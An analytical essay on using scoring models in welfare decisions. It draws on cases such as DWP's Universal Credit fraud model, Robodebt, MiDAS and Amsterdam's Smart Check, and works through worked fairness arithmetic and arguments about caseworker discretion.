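# Whether Well-Tested Scoring Models Should Decide Welfare Claims, and What Caseworker Judgement Adds

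## Benefit decisions, scoring models and caseworker discretion

A benefit decision is a public body's decision on a person's welfare claim: whether the person qualifies, how much they get, how soon they get it, and whether anyone investigates them. Traditionally, a caseworker (a term that here covers assessors, examiners and delegates) made that decision by reading a file and applying rules. Many public bodies now also use scoring models. A scoring model is a formula that turns facts about a person into a number or category used in the decision. People can write the formula, or software can derive it from past cases.

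Arguments about scoring models tend to start from bad ones, such as MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) reports that MiDAS was switched on by a single administrative decision and took nine years and a $20 million settlement to undo. A harder question is whether a score should decide claims even when the model is carefully built, tested for bias and accurate, and whether something of value is lost when a caseworker no longer judges the case.

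### One claim, from application to payment

One example is Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British benefit that helps disabled people with the extra costs of living and working. The claimant applies to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which gathers evidence, often including an assessment by a health professional. Under the *PIP assessment guide part 1*, a DWP case manager then reviews all the evidence and decides on the award. A claimant who disagrees can ask a different case manager to reconsider, and then appeal to an independent tribunal.

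Decisions on Personal Independence Payment (PIP) already use a scoring model, without AI. The *PIP handbook* lists 12 activities, ten to do with daily living (such as preparing food, washing and managing money) and two with mobility. Claimants get points according to how much difficulty they have. Within each group, 8 points bring the standard rate and 12 the enhanced rate, so the total determines both eligibility and amount. Citizens Advice's page *How the DWP makes a decision on PIP claims* gives the example of Bob, who can walk 50 metres with a stick but can't do it again the same day. He can walk 20 metres repeatedly. Since it is reasonable to expect a person to walk 50 metres more than once a day, only the 20 metres count, and Bob scores 12. Adding up the points is trivial, but deciding which description fits Bob takes work, and a person does it.

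South Africa introduced a relief grant in 2020 and used an automated system to check who was eligible. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley recounts in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the High Court found the system unconstitutional. The government has appealed.

Agencies can also use scores to decide who gets help first when there is not enough for everyone. Los Angeles County uses a predictive system for homelessness prevention, and Dedyaev reports that it substantially reduced homelessness in preliminary evaluations.

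Finally, scoring models can select claims for investigation. New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they can't wait for the first payment, and DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the tool, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines them. The employee doesn't see the score and doesn't know whether the model sent the case, because DWP mixes in randomly chosen requests as a control group.

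IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is also testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Yet a month earlier the department had told Parliament in a written answer that it did not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That answer is consistent with the Advances model only if a check before payment doesn't count as a fraud investigation. A claimant waiting for rent money might not notice the distinction, and in the wider sense "investigation" includes any extra scrutiny triggered by a score.

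### How a score works

Suppose a council can afford to check some of its housing claims for mistakes, and scores every claim to choose which:

score = 3 × (earnings vary from month to month) + 2 × (moved home in the past year) + 2 × (another adult lives at the address) + 1 × (half-years since the last check)

The first three items count as 1 if true and 0 if not. The council checks every claim that scores above the threshold of 6. One claimant works irregular shifts, moved in the spring, lives alone with her children and had her last check a year ago. She scores 3 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 7, so an official checks her claim. If she had not moved, she would have scored 5 and no official would have checked it.

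Officials may set the weights according to what they think goes wrong with claims. In a learned model, software uses past claims whose outcome the council knows to find the weights that best separate the faulty ones from the rest. Such a model often converts the total into a probability, with a formula like p = 1/(1 + e^(9 − score)). A score of 7 then means a 12% chance of a mistake, and a score of 5 means just under 2%. The claimant, with a 7, is over six times as likely as her neighbour with a 5 to have a mistake in her claim. Even if the model is exactly right, 88 of every 100 people with her score have done nothing wrong and get checked anyway.

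The threshold of 6 doesn't follow from the data. A lower threshold catches more mistakes but also flags more people whose claims are correct, and someone has to decide how to weigh one against the other. The formula also can't take into account why she moved.

### Three forms of automation

Which worries apply to automation depends on what the word means. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three meanings.

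The simplest form of automation is coding existing rules. Officials write the policy and programmers translate it into software, which applies it the same way every time. But programmers can mistranslate the policy, and where it is vague they end up deciding what it means without having been given that authority. The software can also record only the facts its designers anticipated. One system for deciding who should get a state-provided caregiver had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee.

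None of that requires machine learning. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, argues that simple rule-based software suits much eligibility screening, while agencies have turned to machine learning for jobs such as flagging fraud. He thinks most of the problems people blame on AI in welfare (suspicion of claimants, opaque decisions, punishment of marginal groups) are much older than AI. That history seems right, but it doesn't make the problems less worrying.

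Software can also imitate past human judgements. With no written rule to translate, the program learns from old decisions to predict what a caseworker would have done. Such a program can be quite compact. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a study of homeless services, used decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, to predict when caseworkers chose scarce transitional housing over ordinary emergency shelter. The trees were at most four questions deep. The study's purpose was to measure discretion, counted as any case where the caseworker departed from the tree's prediction, and not to replace caseworkers. But a council could use a tree like that to allocate housing, and it would then copy its caseworkers' prejudices along with their good sense and make both look objective. The program may also reach the same answers by a worse method. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention essay-marking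 software that can agree with teachers fairly well by rewarding fancy vocabulary, which doesn't test whether the essay makes sense.

The third form learns new rules from data. Officials pick a measurable target, such as whether a claim turns out to be wrong, and the software works out which facts predict it and how much weight each should get. This at least gives every weight a reason. Choosing a target can also force officials to state aims they might otherwise leave unstated. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite research by Johnson and Zhang on American housing authorities, which put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and rarely explained why. The danger is that the decisions now depend on the choice of target. One American healthcare system chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. It underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because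 they had cost less to treat than other patients who were equally sick.

In practice, predicting outcomes and imitating officials are hard to separate. DWP counts a referral from its Advances model as correct when an official then refuses the advance, and it trains the model on past outcomes of this kind. So the "fraud" that the model predicts is partly the opinion of earlier officials. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that a target that seems objective can contain human judgement in this way.

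### Discretion and the street-level bureaucrat

Discretion is an official's room to choose among lawful decisions based on the particular case. The classic account is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Street-level bureaucrats are public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, judges and welfare workers. Legislators and senior officials set the benefit levels and the categories of eligibility. But workers have too many cases and too few resources to treat each client individually, so they sort people into types and develop routines for each type. Across an office, those routines become the policy that people actually encounter, whatever the statute says. Lipsky points out that welfare offices can limit how many people seek help even though their staff don't usually tell anyone not to apply.

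DWP is still under time pressure. Its target is for three in every four new PIP claims to take no more than 75 working days, but in 2024–25 only a little over half were that quick, according to Credit Connect's *People risk being pushed into poverty by DWP’s ‘unacceptable’ poor service* (2026).

Lipsky thought that mass processing could be fair and appropriate at its best, but that at its worst it gave way to favouritism and stereotyping. Defenders of caseworkers therefore can't assume that the alternative to a model is a patient official who listens to the whole story. Still, Lipsky did not want to replace caseworkers, and wrote that society is not prepared "to abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines". One reason for concern about automation, according to Dedyaev, is that a frontline official could soften a rule in a single case, whereas a rule in code stays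 the same until someone redesigns the system.

When an agency uses a scoring model, caseworkers' discretion depends largely on their power to override it, which means replacing the model's result with a different one. The Australian government took that power away from assessors using its aged care tool. Under full automation, the model's result becomes the decision, and no caseworker may change it first.

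### What "performs well" can mean

People who agree that a model performs well may be agreeing to quite different things.

At a minimum, "well-tested" can mean that a model passes its own tests. DWP's Advances model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how often the model referred each group with how often officials then confirmed the suspicion. Both rates were higher for claimants under 35 than for those aged 35 to 44, which DWP took as a good sign. For some other age groups, and for people who weren't UK nationals, the model made more referrals without a matching rise in confirmed fraud. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", kept the model running and promised to retrain it. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test, because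 too few of the referred claimants had answered its equality questions, so it did not test for race, sex or disability. Amsterdam also ran bias tests on its own model, Smart Check.

A stronger claim is that the model makes fewer or less serious errors than caseworkers. The threefold figure doesn't establish this, since it compares the model with chance, not with officials choosing whom to check. Caseworkers may still make enough errors for a model to do better. The *Report on Accounts* (2026) from the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor, put overpayments from official error at £1.1 billion in 2025–26 and underpayments at £1.2 billion. Each is around half a percent of benefit spending or less. These figures combine delays with mistaken assessments, so they can't be used to calculate a caseworker's error rate. Comparing the seriousness of errors also requires a judgement about,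 for example, whether wrongly refusing a rent payment is worse than making a small overpayment.

The strongest claim is that the model is as accurate as any method could be, given what anyone can know when the decision is made. This would be very hard to prove, since someone might always find a better method. Even if it were true, the model could still make many mistakes, because some of what happens to people can't be predicted. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that a typical model in use has an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random person who goes on to have the outcome above a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. They write that if a model wrongly predicts abuse and a family loses a child, it is "cold comfort" that no better prediction was possible.

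### Two kinds of objection

Better performance would answer some objections to a scoring model, but objections of principle would remain however well it worked. The objection to DWP's extra referrals of foreign nationals is about performance, so retraining the model would answer it if that fixed the disparity. A claimant who thinks a human being should hear them out before the state turns them down has an objection of principle, which retraining can't answer. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan want questions of principle settled first. They note that organisations can fairly easily equalise decisions between groups without ever asking whether they should use the system at all.

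Many objections could be of either kind until the person making them explains further. One example is the appeal to individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits and not by generalising from other cases. The woman in the council example might say it's unfair to suspect her because other people who moved house had mistakes in their claims. If she means that the formula ignored something relevant, such as her years of accurate paperwork, the council can add it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, following the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, think such complaints are usually about missing information of this sort, since even an insurer that records how a particular customer drives has to compare the recording with other people's. But she might mean that no pattern in other people's claims should count against her at all. Then more data won't help, and her complaint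 also applies to any caseworker who judges her by other claimants he has seen.

Objections to a model's goal should also be separated from objections to the model itself. If the healthcare system wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, predicting costs was a mistake that a better target would fix. If it only wanted to save money, the model worked as intended and the objection is to the system's goal. Benefit decisions can also feel impersonal when people make them. Human officials award the points for PIP, and the Timms Review, an official inquiry into PIP, found that the benefit does not fully consider people's needs and can be dehumanising, according to the summary in *The future of Personal Independence Payments* (Gopal, 2026).

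There are three main positions on using models in welfare decisions. Some people would replace caseworkers with models, at least for some decisions, because they want consistency, speed and lower costs and expect fewer mistakes. Others would use models to assist caseworkers, either by advising them or by selecting which files they open, as DWP does with advances. A third group would not score claimants at all, either because they expect the models to go wrong or because they think the state owes people something that a score can't provide. Someone might also hold different positions on different stages of a claim, such as accepting a score that picks out files for a second look but wanting a person to decide how much help a claimant needs.

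## Does the decision call for a fact, a forecast or a judgement?

A public body has to say what it is deciding before it asks whether a score should decide a claim. Some benefit decisions depend on a present fact, such as whether a child is under 16. Some depend on a forecast, such as whether a person will still be unemployed next year. Others require a judgement under an open standard, such as how much help a person needs. Most claims involve a mixture, and a score can settle some parts much more fully than others.

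Britain pays Child Benefit to people responsible for a child under 16, or under 20 if the child stays in approved education or training. Software can calculate the child's age from the recorded date of birth, with no weights or threshold. An agency could build a model that guessed ages from school records, and it might be right 99% of the time, but the agency would have no reason to use it with a birth certificate on file. A score might still help the agency choose which claims to check, for instance where a 17-year-old may have left college without anyone reporting it. The score estimates this from what similar teenagers usually do, so the agency should call the college and stop the payment only if the student has left.

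In the automated debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt, Australian officials used an estimate in place of a fact that payslips could have established. They averaged each person's annual income, treated the average as what that person had earned every fortnight, and demanded money back from people whose benefit claims didn't match it.

One decision in United States unemployment insurance calls for a forecast. In the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services programme, a model estimates how likely claimants are to use up their benefits, or how long they will claim, and those at high risk have to attend job-search help or training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that scored claimants from 1 to 20. No document available today could show whether a claimant who scores 17 will find work by the summer, so a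 score is at least the right sort of answer, and the agency can check later how often its forecasts came true. But even a perfect forecast would not settle whether the training would help this claimant, or whether the agency should make her attend.

Some decisions call for a judgement. Suppose a council must give disabled residents the help they reasonably need to live at home. Two women apply, and both struggle to wash and cook. One has a sister who comes round most evenings and is getting worn out. The other has nobody, and would rather have a lift to choir practice than a hot meal. A score can add up their difficulties and show how many hours the council gave to people with similar totals, but it can't determine whether the first woman should get less help because of her sister, or whether choir is a need. Past files only show what earlier caseworkers thought about these questions.

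Many American cities have tried to score need itself. The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire the firm OrgCode developed in 2013, ranks homeless people by vulnerability so that scarce housing support goes to the most vulnerable. Completing it takes an hour-long conversation with a caseworker, much of it about stigmatised parts of the person's life. Liu and colleagues think a standard assessment can improve on luck, queues and uneven caseworker discretion. But evaluations suggested that this one missed some people's vulnerability and that certain groups did worse under it. OrgCode announced that cities should phase it out.

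Legislators can also turn one kind of question into another. PIP's points system does this with need, so officials make much of the judgement when they draft the descriptions that earn points. Some judgement remains in each case, as when someone had to decide how far Bob could reasonably be expected to walk.

### What people think a benefit decision is

People who disagree about automation often disagree about what an official is doing when deciding a claim. The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw noticed this in debates about disability benefits. His *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) describes three models of administrative justice, which he defined as the features of a decision process that give people reasons to accept its results. Halliday and Scott explain the models clearly in *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice*.

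In the model Mashaw called bureaucratic rationality, legislators have already decided who deserves the benefit. The agency's job is to apply their rules accurately, consistently and at a reasonable cost, and personal discretion interferes with this. Under the professional treatment model, the official is more like a doctor, who matches the available help to the client's needs and changes it if it works badly. The moral judgment model comes from the courts. Whether someone is deserving or responsible is more than a question of fact, so the claimant must have a full and equal chance to argue for what they think they are owed.

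Suppose a model decides disability claims and matches the legal definition more often than officials do. Someone who holds the bureaucratic view should welcome this. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues along these lines that machine learning might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than current practice does. Someone who holds the professional view will treat the score as a doctor treats a blood test, as useful information for making their own decision. On the moral view, the claimant still hasn't had a hearing, however accurate the result. The Regulatory Review's *Building Empathy Into an Automated State* (2024) reflects more than one of these views. It describes a system that reads medical records and calculates whether a claimant meets a set probability of qualifying, and suggests that such a government might be fairer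 but might also have even less empathy than today's bureaucracy.

The models don't suit every decision equally well. Checking a child's date of birth doesn't call for a hearing or professional treatment. All three models could apply to the home-care claim, which makes it harder to automate without favouring one of them. Mashaw thought each model attractive but expected the dominant one in any agency to displace the others. That can happen without anyone deciding it should. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, reads Robodebt as a case where technology replaced one model of justice with another. He contrasts it with *Loomis*, an American criminal sentencing case in which the court let a risk score inform the judge's moral judgement but not replace it.

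Some evidence suggests that people involved in the same benefit hold different views of this sort. Halliday, Meers and Tomlinson, in *Procedural Legitimacy Logics within the Digital Welfare State*, interviewed 12 senior DWP officials, 19 welfare rights advisers and 19 claimants about Universal Credit. The officials described it as a service that should be clear, accurate and efficient, and seemed to think much less about "decisions" than legal scholars do. Advisers wanted people to get what the law entitled them to. Claimants cared most about whether their dealings with the state felt respectful. Fifty interviews can't show how common each view is, and recruiting claimants on social media probably left out the people who struggle most with an online benefit. Still, an official who proves that a new tool is quick and accurate may not have addressed what bothers claimants.

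### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and then basing an organisation's decisions about those individuals on the prediction. The definition excludes software that applies hand-written eligibility rules, and they give Indiana's automated welfare system as an example. PIP points also fall outside the definition. Fraud scores are a borderline case, because a claim is already honest or dishonest when the model scores it.

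To find out how common the practice is, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, including New York Times stories about algorithms, papers from a machine-learning conference and descriptions of data-science contests. They found 47 possible applications and examined eight that were widespread, well documented and important in people's lives. The eight predict pretrial risk (a tool called COMPAS), child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of college, creditworthiness, suicide, medical risk and life insurance risk. None is used to decide claims for cash benefits. The closest is probably the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses when deciding whether to investigate a family.

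But their seven criticisms apply fairly easily to welfare. Suppose a job agency has 100 places on a training course and gives them to the claimants with the highest predicted chance of being unemployed in a year.

The agency has to predict something that it records. It wants people to find steady work, but its files show only when benefit payments stopped, so a woman who gave up claiming and moved in with her parents is counted as a success. Wang and colleagues call this a mismatch between the target, which is what the model predicts, and the construct, which is what the organisation cares about. The healthcare system that predicted costs instead of need had the same flaw. This is mostly a performance objection, because the agency could follow people up and record whether they had jobs. It becomes an objection of principle if people disagree about what the agency should want for claimants,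 because better records can't resolve that disagreement.

The agency may also train its model on people unlike those it now has to assess (a distribution shift). Its data might come from before the local car plant closed, or from another region. Some places adopted a bail tool built on data in which violent reoffending was more than ten times as common as it was locally, and they locked up too many people as a result. Earlier help can also make a model misleading. One hospital model rated asthma patients as low risk because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they did well. If caseworkers have always put single parents on the training course and the course works, the records will show single parents finding jobs quickly, and an agency that follows the new model may stop sending them on it. This is again an objection about performance, and fresh data and a record of who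 received what help would largely answer it.

Another objection comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to aim at it. If long gaps in employment raise a claimant's priority, taking a month of temporary work could lose her a place on the course, so even an honest claimant might turn the work down. American transplant officials rejected a scoring system for kidneys partly because it would have given patients a reason to neglect the kidneys they had. An agency can drop the facts that people can easily change, but this usually makes the model less accurate, so this is also an objection about performance.

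Even if an agency did all this, lives would still be hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that COMPAS, which had access to 137 facts about each defendant, did hardly any better than a simple formula that used two. Liu and colleagues describe a larger test, the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers used a long-running study of children and their families to predict outcomes such as eviction, layoffs and school grades. Machine learning performed about as well as simple models with a few well-chosen variables. Later interviews with the families showed that things the surveys hadn't recorded had mattered a great deal. A more sophisticated model wouldn't solve that problem, because the information isn't in the file. This is still an objection about performance, since it wouldn't apply to a model that made no mistakes. But some performance objections may be permanent,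 so an agency shouldn't assume it can get a better model just because one would fix the problem.

The model may also make more mistakes about some groups than others. Suppose employers discriminate against migrants, who therefore stay unemployed longer. When the true rates of long-term unemployment differ like this, an imperfect model whose scores mean the same thing for both groups can't also give them equal rates of false alarms. Choosing which kind of equality to give up is a political decision. Perfect prediction would remove the mathematical conflict but not the discrimination that made the forecast true. The effect on migrants then depends on how the agency uses the score. They get more training places if it gives training to people with poor prospects, but if it denies those people help, the state turns migrants away as employers did, and the objection to that is one of principle.

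A claimant who is refused a place can prove that the agency has her date of birth wrong, but she would struggle to disprove a forecast that she would probably find work anyway. Wang and colleagues say that a proper challenge requires an explanation, access to the data and someone able to correct the result, and that providing all this uses up the savings from automation. None of their eight examples seemed to do it well. They also point to the Netherlands, where a fraud-detection system led to false accusations against about 30,000 parents and the government eventually resigned. The objection is one of principle, because a claimant has the same right to challenge a decision however accurate the model is. But it applies more to cheap automation than to scores themselves, since an agency that paid for explanations and appeals would have met most of it.

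Their remaining criticism is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The agency knows who is likely to stay unemployed but not whom the course would help. A more accurate forecast wouldn't fix this, but a different kind of model might. The objection is therefore about performance, as long as "working better" means helping more people and not just forecasting better.

Most of the seven objections, then, are about performance, as the authors intended. They left out wider complaints about the institutions that use these systems, and tested the systems against the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. They claim that engineers can't remove the flaws without giving up what made the approach attractive.

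Wang and colleagues have changed the wording of their conclusion. The abstract of their 2022 draft called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", whereas that of the 2024 journal version says that the problems "cause it to fail on its own terms". These claims differ, because a system that kept its developers' promises would not fail on its own terms but might still be an illegitimate use of state power. Wang and colleagues may not have changed their minds, though. The 2023 draft used both phrases, and their project page still calls such systems "illegitimate by default" unless the developer can show how they avoid the flaws. Every version puts the burden of proof on the developers.

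The evidence for such a broad conclusion is uneven. The paper checks seven criticisms against eight applications, and for more than half of the 56 combinations it has only partial or circumstantial evidence. It attributes this largely to developers' secrecy, which is plausible, but the evidence is still partial. The eight applications were also chosen for their importance, not at random. The case for extending the conclusion to other systems therefore rests on the paper's reasoning about how developers build such models, which does seem to apply to the job agency.

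They don't propose a ban either, but they would demand more justification when a government is deciding, when the consequences are severe, when people can't go elsewhere and when the decision imposes a burden. Welfare decisions often meet all of these conditions; a claimant can't, for example, take her claim to another agency with a different model.

### Predicting who will struggle and choosing whom to help

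Liu and colleagues examine the gap between prediction and decision in much more depth. Let p0 be a claimant's chance of being unemployed in a year without the training course, and p1 the chance with it. An ordinary risk score ranks people by p0. If the agency wants to reduce unemployment as much as possible, it should rank them by p0 − p1, which is how much the course lowers their chance of being unemployed.

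Suppose the course would cut Amir's chance of being unemployed at the end of the year only from 80% to 78%, because his main problem is a bad back. It would cut Beth's from 50% to 25%, because she lacks only a certificate. The risk score ranks Amir first, and its forecasts of 80% and 50% may both be exactly right. But if the agency gives all 100 places to people like Amir, it can expect two fewer of them to be unemployed at the end of the year, compared with 25 fewer if it gives the places to people like Beth.

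Something like this happened in the American unemployment programme. Black and colleagues studied a version whose model predicted better than earlier models in other states. Yet Liu and colleagues report that claimants' predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much they gained from the programme, so a better forecast would have done little to direct help to the people who could benefit from it.

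Sometimes a forecast is nearly enough. In an influential defence of using predictions in policy, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it doesn't affect the weather, and we already know what an umbrella does in the rain, so we only have to predict the rain. Wang and colleagues say they came across no real problem of this sort. Liu and colleagues suggest that the homelessness prevention programme in Los Angeles County may be one. If a large cash payment keeps almost anyone in their home, the main difficulty is finding the people who are about to lose theirs. The county can test whether the payments work that well.

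A model of p0 − p1 is harder to build than an ordinary risk score because nobody can observe the same person both taking the course and not taking it. The agency has to compare different people, preferably after assigning places at random, and its estimates will be less certain. Ranking people by p0 − p1 also raises a moral difficulty, because Amir is worse off than Beth and some people would say that he has the stronger claim even though the course helps him less. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good ethical reasons to put the neediest first, but they want agencies to state and defend that choice. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* lists desert, need, efficiency and equality among the possible principles, and data about Amir and Beth cannot determine which one the agency should use.

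### Should an entitlement ever depend on a forecast?

Some people hold that an entitlement should never depend on a statistical forecast about people like the claimant, however good the model. They could cite a principle of American administrative law, identified by Bell (2021), that officials should judge people individually and by criteria announced in advance. Forecasts can also make it hard for people to plan. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk, so families no longer know when a teenager will be able to drive. Someone who relies on a benefit to pay her rent has more to lose from such uncertainty.

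Entitlements already depend on some forecasts, so it is too strong to say they never should. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) normally requires that a person's difficulties have lasted three months and are likely to last at least nine more. A doctor who expects a broken hip to heal by spring is relying on how other people's hips have healed, and few people think it unfair to ask for that prognosis. It concerns the claimant's own condition, and she can challenge it with a scan or a second opinion. She has no similar way to challenge a prediction that draws on her postcode and age. Both generalise from other people, so the difference is one of degree, but it affects whether she can argue her case.

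If the law promises money to everyone who meets a condition, it seems right to pay any claimant who meets it. A prediction that people like her usually don't meet it is at most a reason to check her claim. If the condition is itself about the future, officials have to make a forecast, but they should base it on evidence the claimant can see and dispute.

Places on a training course, by contrast, have to be rationed. When 400 people qualify for 100 places, 300 will go without however the agency chooses, and none of the applicants has a legal right to one. Caseworkers also make forecasts. An official who passes over a man because "he won't stick at it" is predicting what he will do from what other claimants have done, usually without writing down the reasons or later checking how often such predictions were right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement can be inconsistent, costly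 and biased.

This is a good reply to someone who would rule out forecasts and keep caseworkers' hunches, but it doesn't show that a score is the best way to ration places. The agency could fund more places. It could set priorities by category, such as putting people who have been unemployed for over a year first, which is crude and open to lobbying but lets claimants see where they stand. Or it could hold a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Wang and colleagues like lotteries because an agency that uses one admits that nobody can predict well who will succeed, though they doubt that lotteries suit decisions such as bail, where equal treatment is a stricter requirement.

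A lottery for places on the training course would have practical advantages as well as being honest. If risk scores are unrelated to how much people gain, as Black and colleagues found, drawing names at random should reduce unemployment about as much as ranking people by risk. It would also let the agency find out whom the course helps, by comparing similar people who did and didn't get a place. To justify ranking by risk, the agency would then have to defend the claim that the people most likely to stay unemployed deserve the places because of their need, even if they don't gain more.

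## What a bias test shows: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Choosing whom to investigate looks easier for a model than choosing whom to train, because a claim is already right or wrong when the model scores it. Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check for this purpose in 2019 and tested it for bias with unusual care. Rotterdam admitted that it had never tested its own fraud model for bias, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

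When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. They may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home, which can delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped that Smart Check would eventually take over this first screening and send investigators fewer applications, a larger share of which would contain mistakes. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone overpaid has to repay the money. In one document, the city projected that the model would spare up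 to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the applicant, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 facts, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. An official then checked whether it deserved investigation, a colleague investigated, and someone in another department made the decision, according to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*.

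The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. It admitted that these labels were partly subjective. This limits any bias test, because a "wrong" flag is one that officials disagreed with. If officials were too ready to see problems in migrants' applications, the test would count some unfair flags as correct.

### Four measures of the same model

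Lighthouse Reports published results for the first version of the model, split by citizenship. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, and 137 of those flags were wrong. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, and 177 of those flags were wrong. The published rates also imply that 470 of the Dutch applicants and 597 of the non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating, which leaves 530 Dutch and 403 non-Dutch applicants who weren't. The shares worth investigating are far too high for ordinary applicants, so the figures are more useful for comparing measures of fairness than for estimating how many people Amsterdam would have investigated.

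| Measure | What it divides | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | everyone flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Statistical parity means that the share flagged is the same in each group, and here the model fails badly. It also does worse by non-Dutch applicants on the false positive share and the false positive rate. But the false discovery rate is worse for Dutch applicants, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. Someone who looked only at that number could conclude that the model was too suspicious of the Dutch. (That wouldn't prove it held them to a stricter standard, since the threshold was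 the same for everyone. A group with more people far above the threshold will tend to have fewer wrong flags.)

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because officials wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. They thought the false discovery rate focused too much on efficiency.

The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, and Lighthouse Reports sometimes calls both the "false positive rate". Suppose the city had fully succeeded, and the model wrongly flagged 150 of every 1,000 people in each group. The 150 Dutch people would come from the 530 who had done nothing to deserve a flag, a false positive rate of 28%. The 150 non-Dutch people would come from only 403, a rate of 37%. So a non-Dutch applicant with a good application would still be more likely to be flagged than a similar Dutch applicant, even though the model had passed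 the city's test.

In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published proofs that conflicts like this are unavoidable. For a model that flags people or doesn't, the result takes a few lines. Let p be the share of a group that is worth investigating, C the share of those people that the model catches, and D the false discovery rate. The model correctly flags p × C of the group. For each correct flag it makes D/(1 − D) wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the people who weren't worth investigating gives:

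false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × D/(1 − D) × C

If two groups have the same D and C but a different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. Suppose the model caught half the people worth investigating in each group, and 40% of its flags in each group were wrong. With Amsterdam's figures, it would then wrongly flag 30% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 49% of the blameless non-Dutch ones.

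Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version of this for scores. Suppose every score is accurate in both groups, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 in each group are worth investigating. Then the groups can't match on both the average score of people worth investigating and the average score of blameless people, unless the same share of each group is worth investigating or the model predicts perfectly.

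A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, although Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to whack-a-mole and claims that every improvement on one measure makes another worse. A perfect model would close every gap except the one in the share flagged, which would be 47% against 60%. Whether that gap is unfair depends on why the groups differ, which the table doesn't show.

### The correction and the pilot

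The city ran its first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

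To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse for the other cases. This made facts correlated with a non-Western nationality weaker evidence of a bad application, so the model learned to rely on them less.

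In testing, this nearly closed the gap in the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The model also became much more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, a bias the city hadn't checked for. Still, internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. The entry still lists this as an advantage, though the city has marked the model as out of use.

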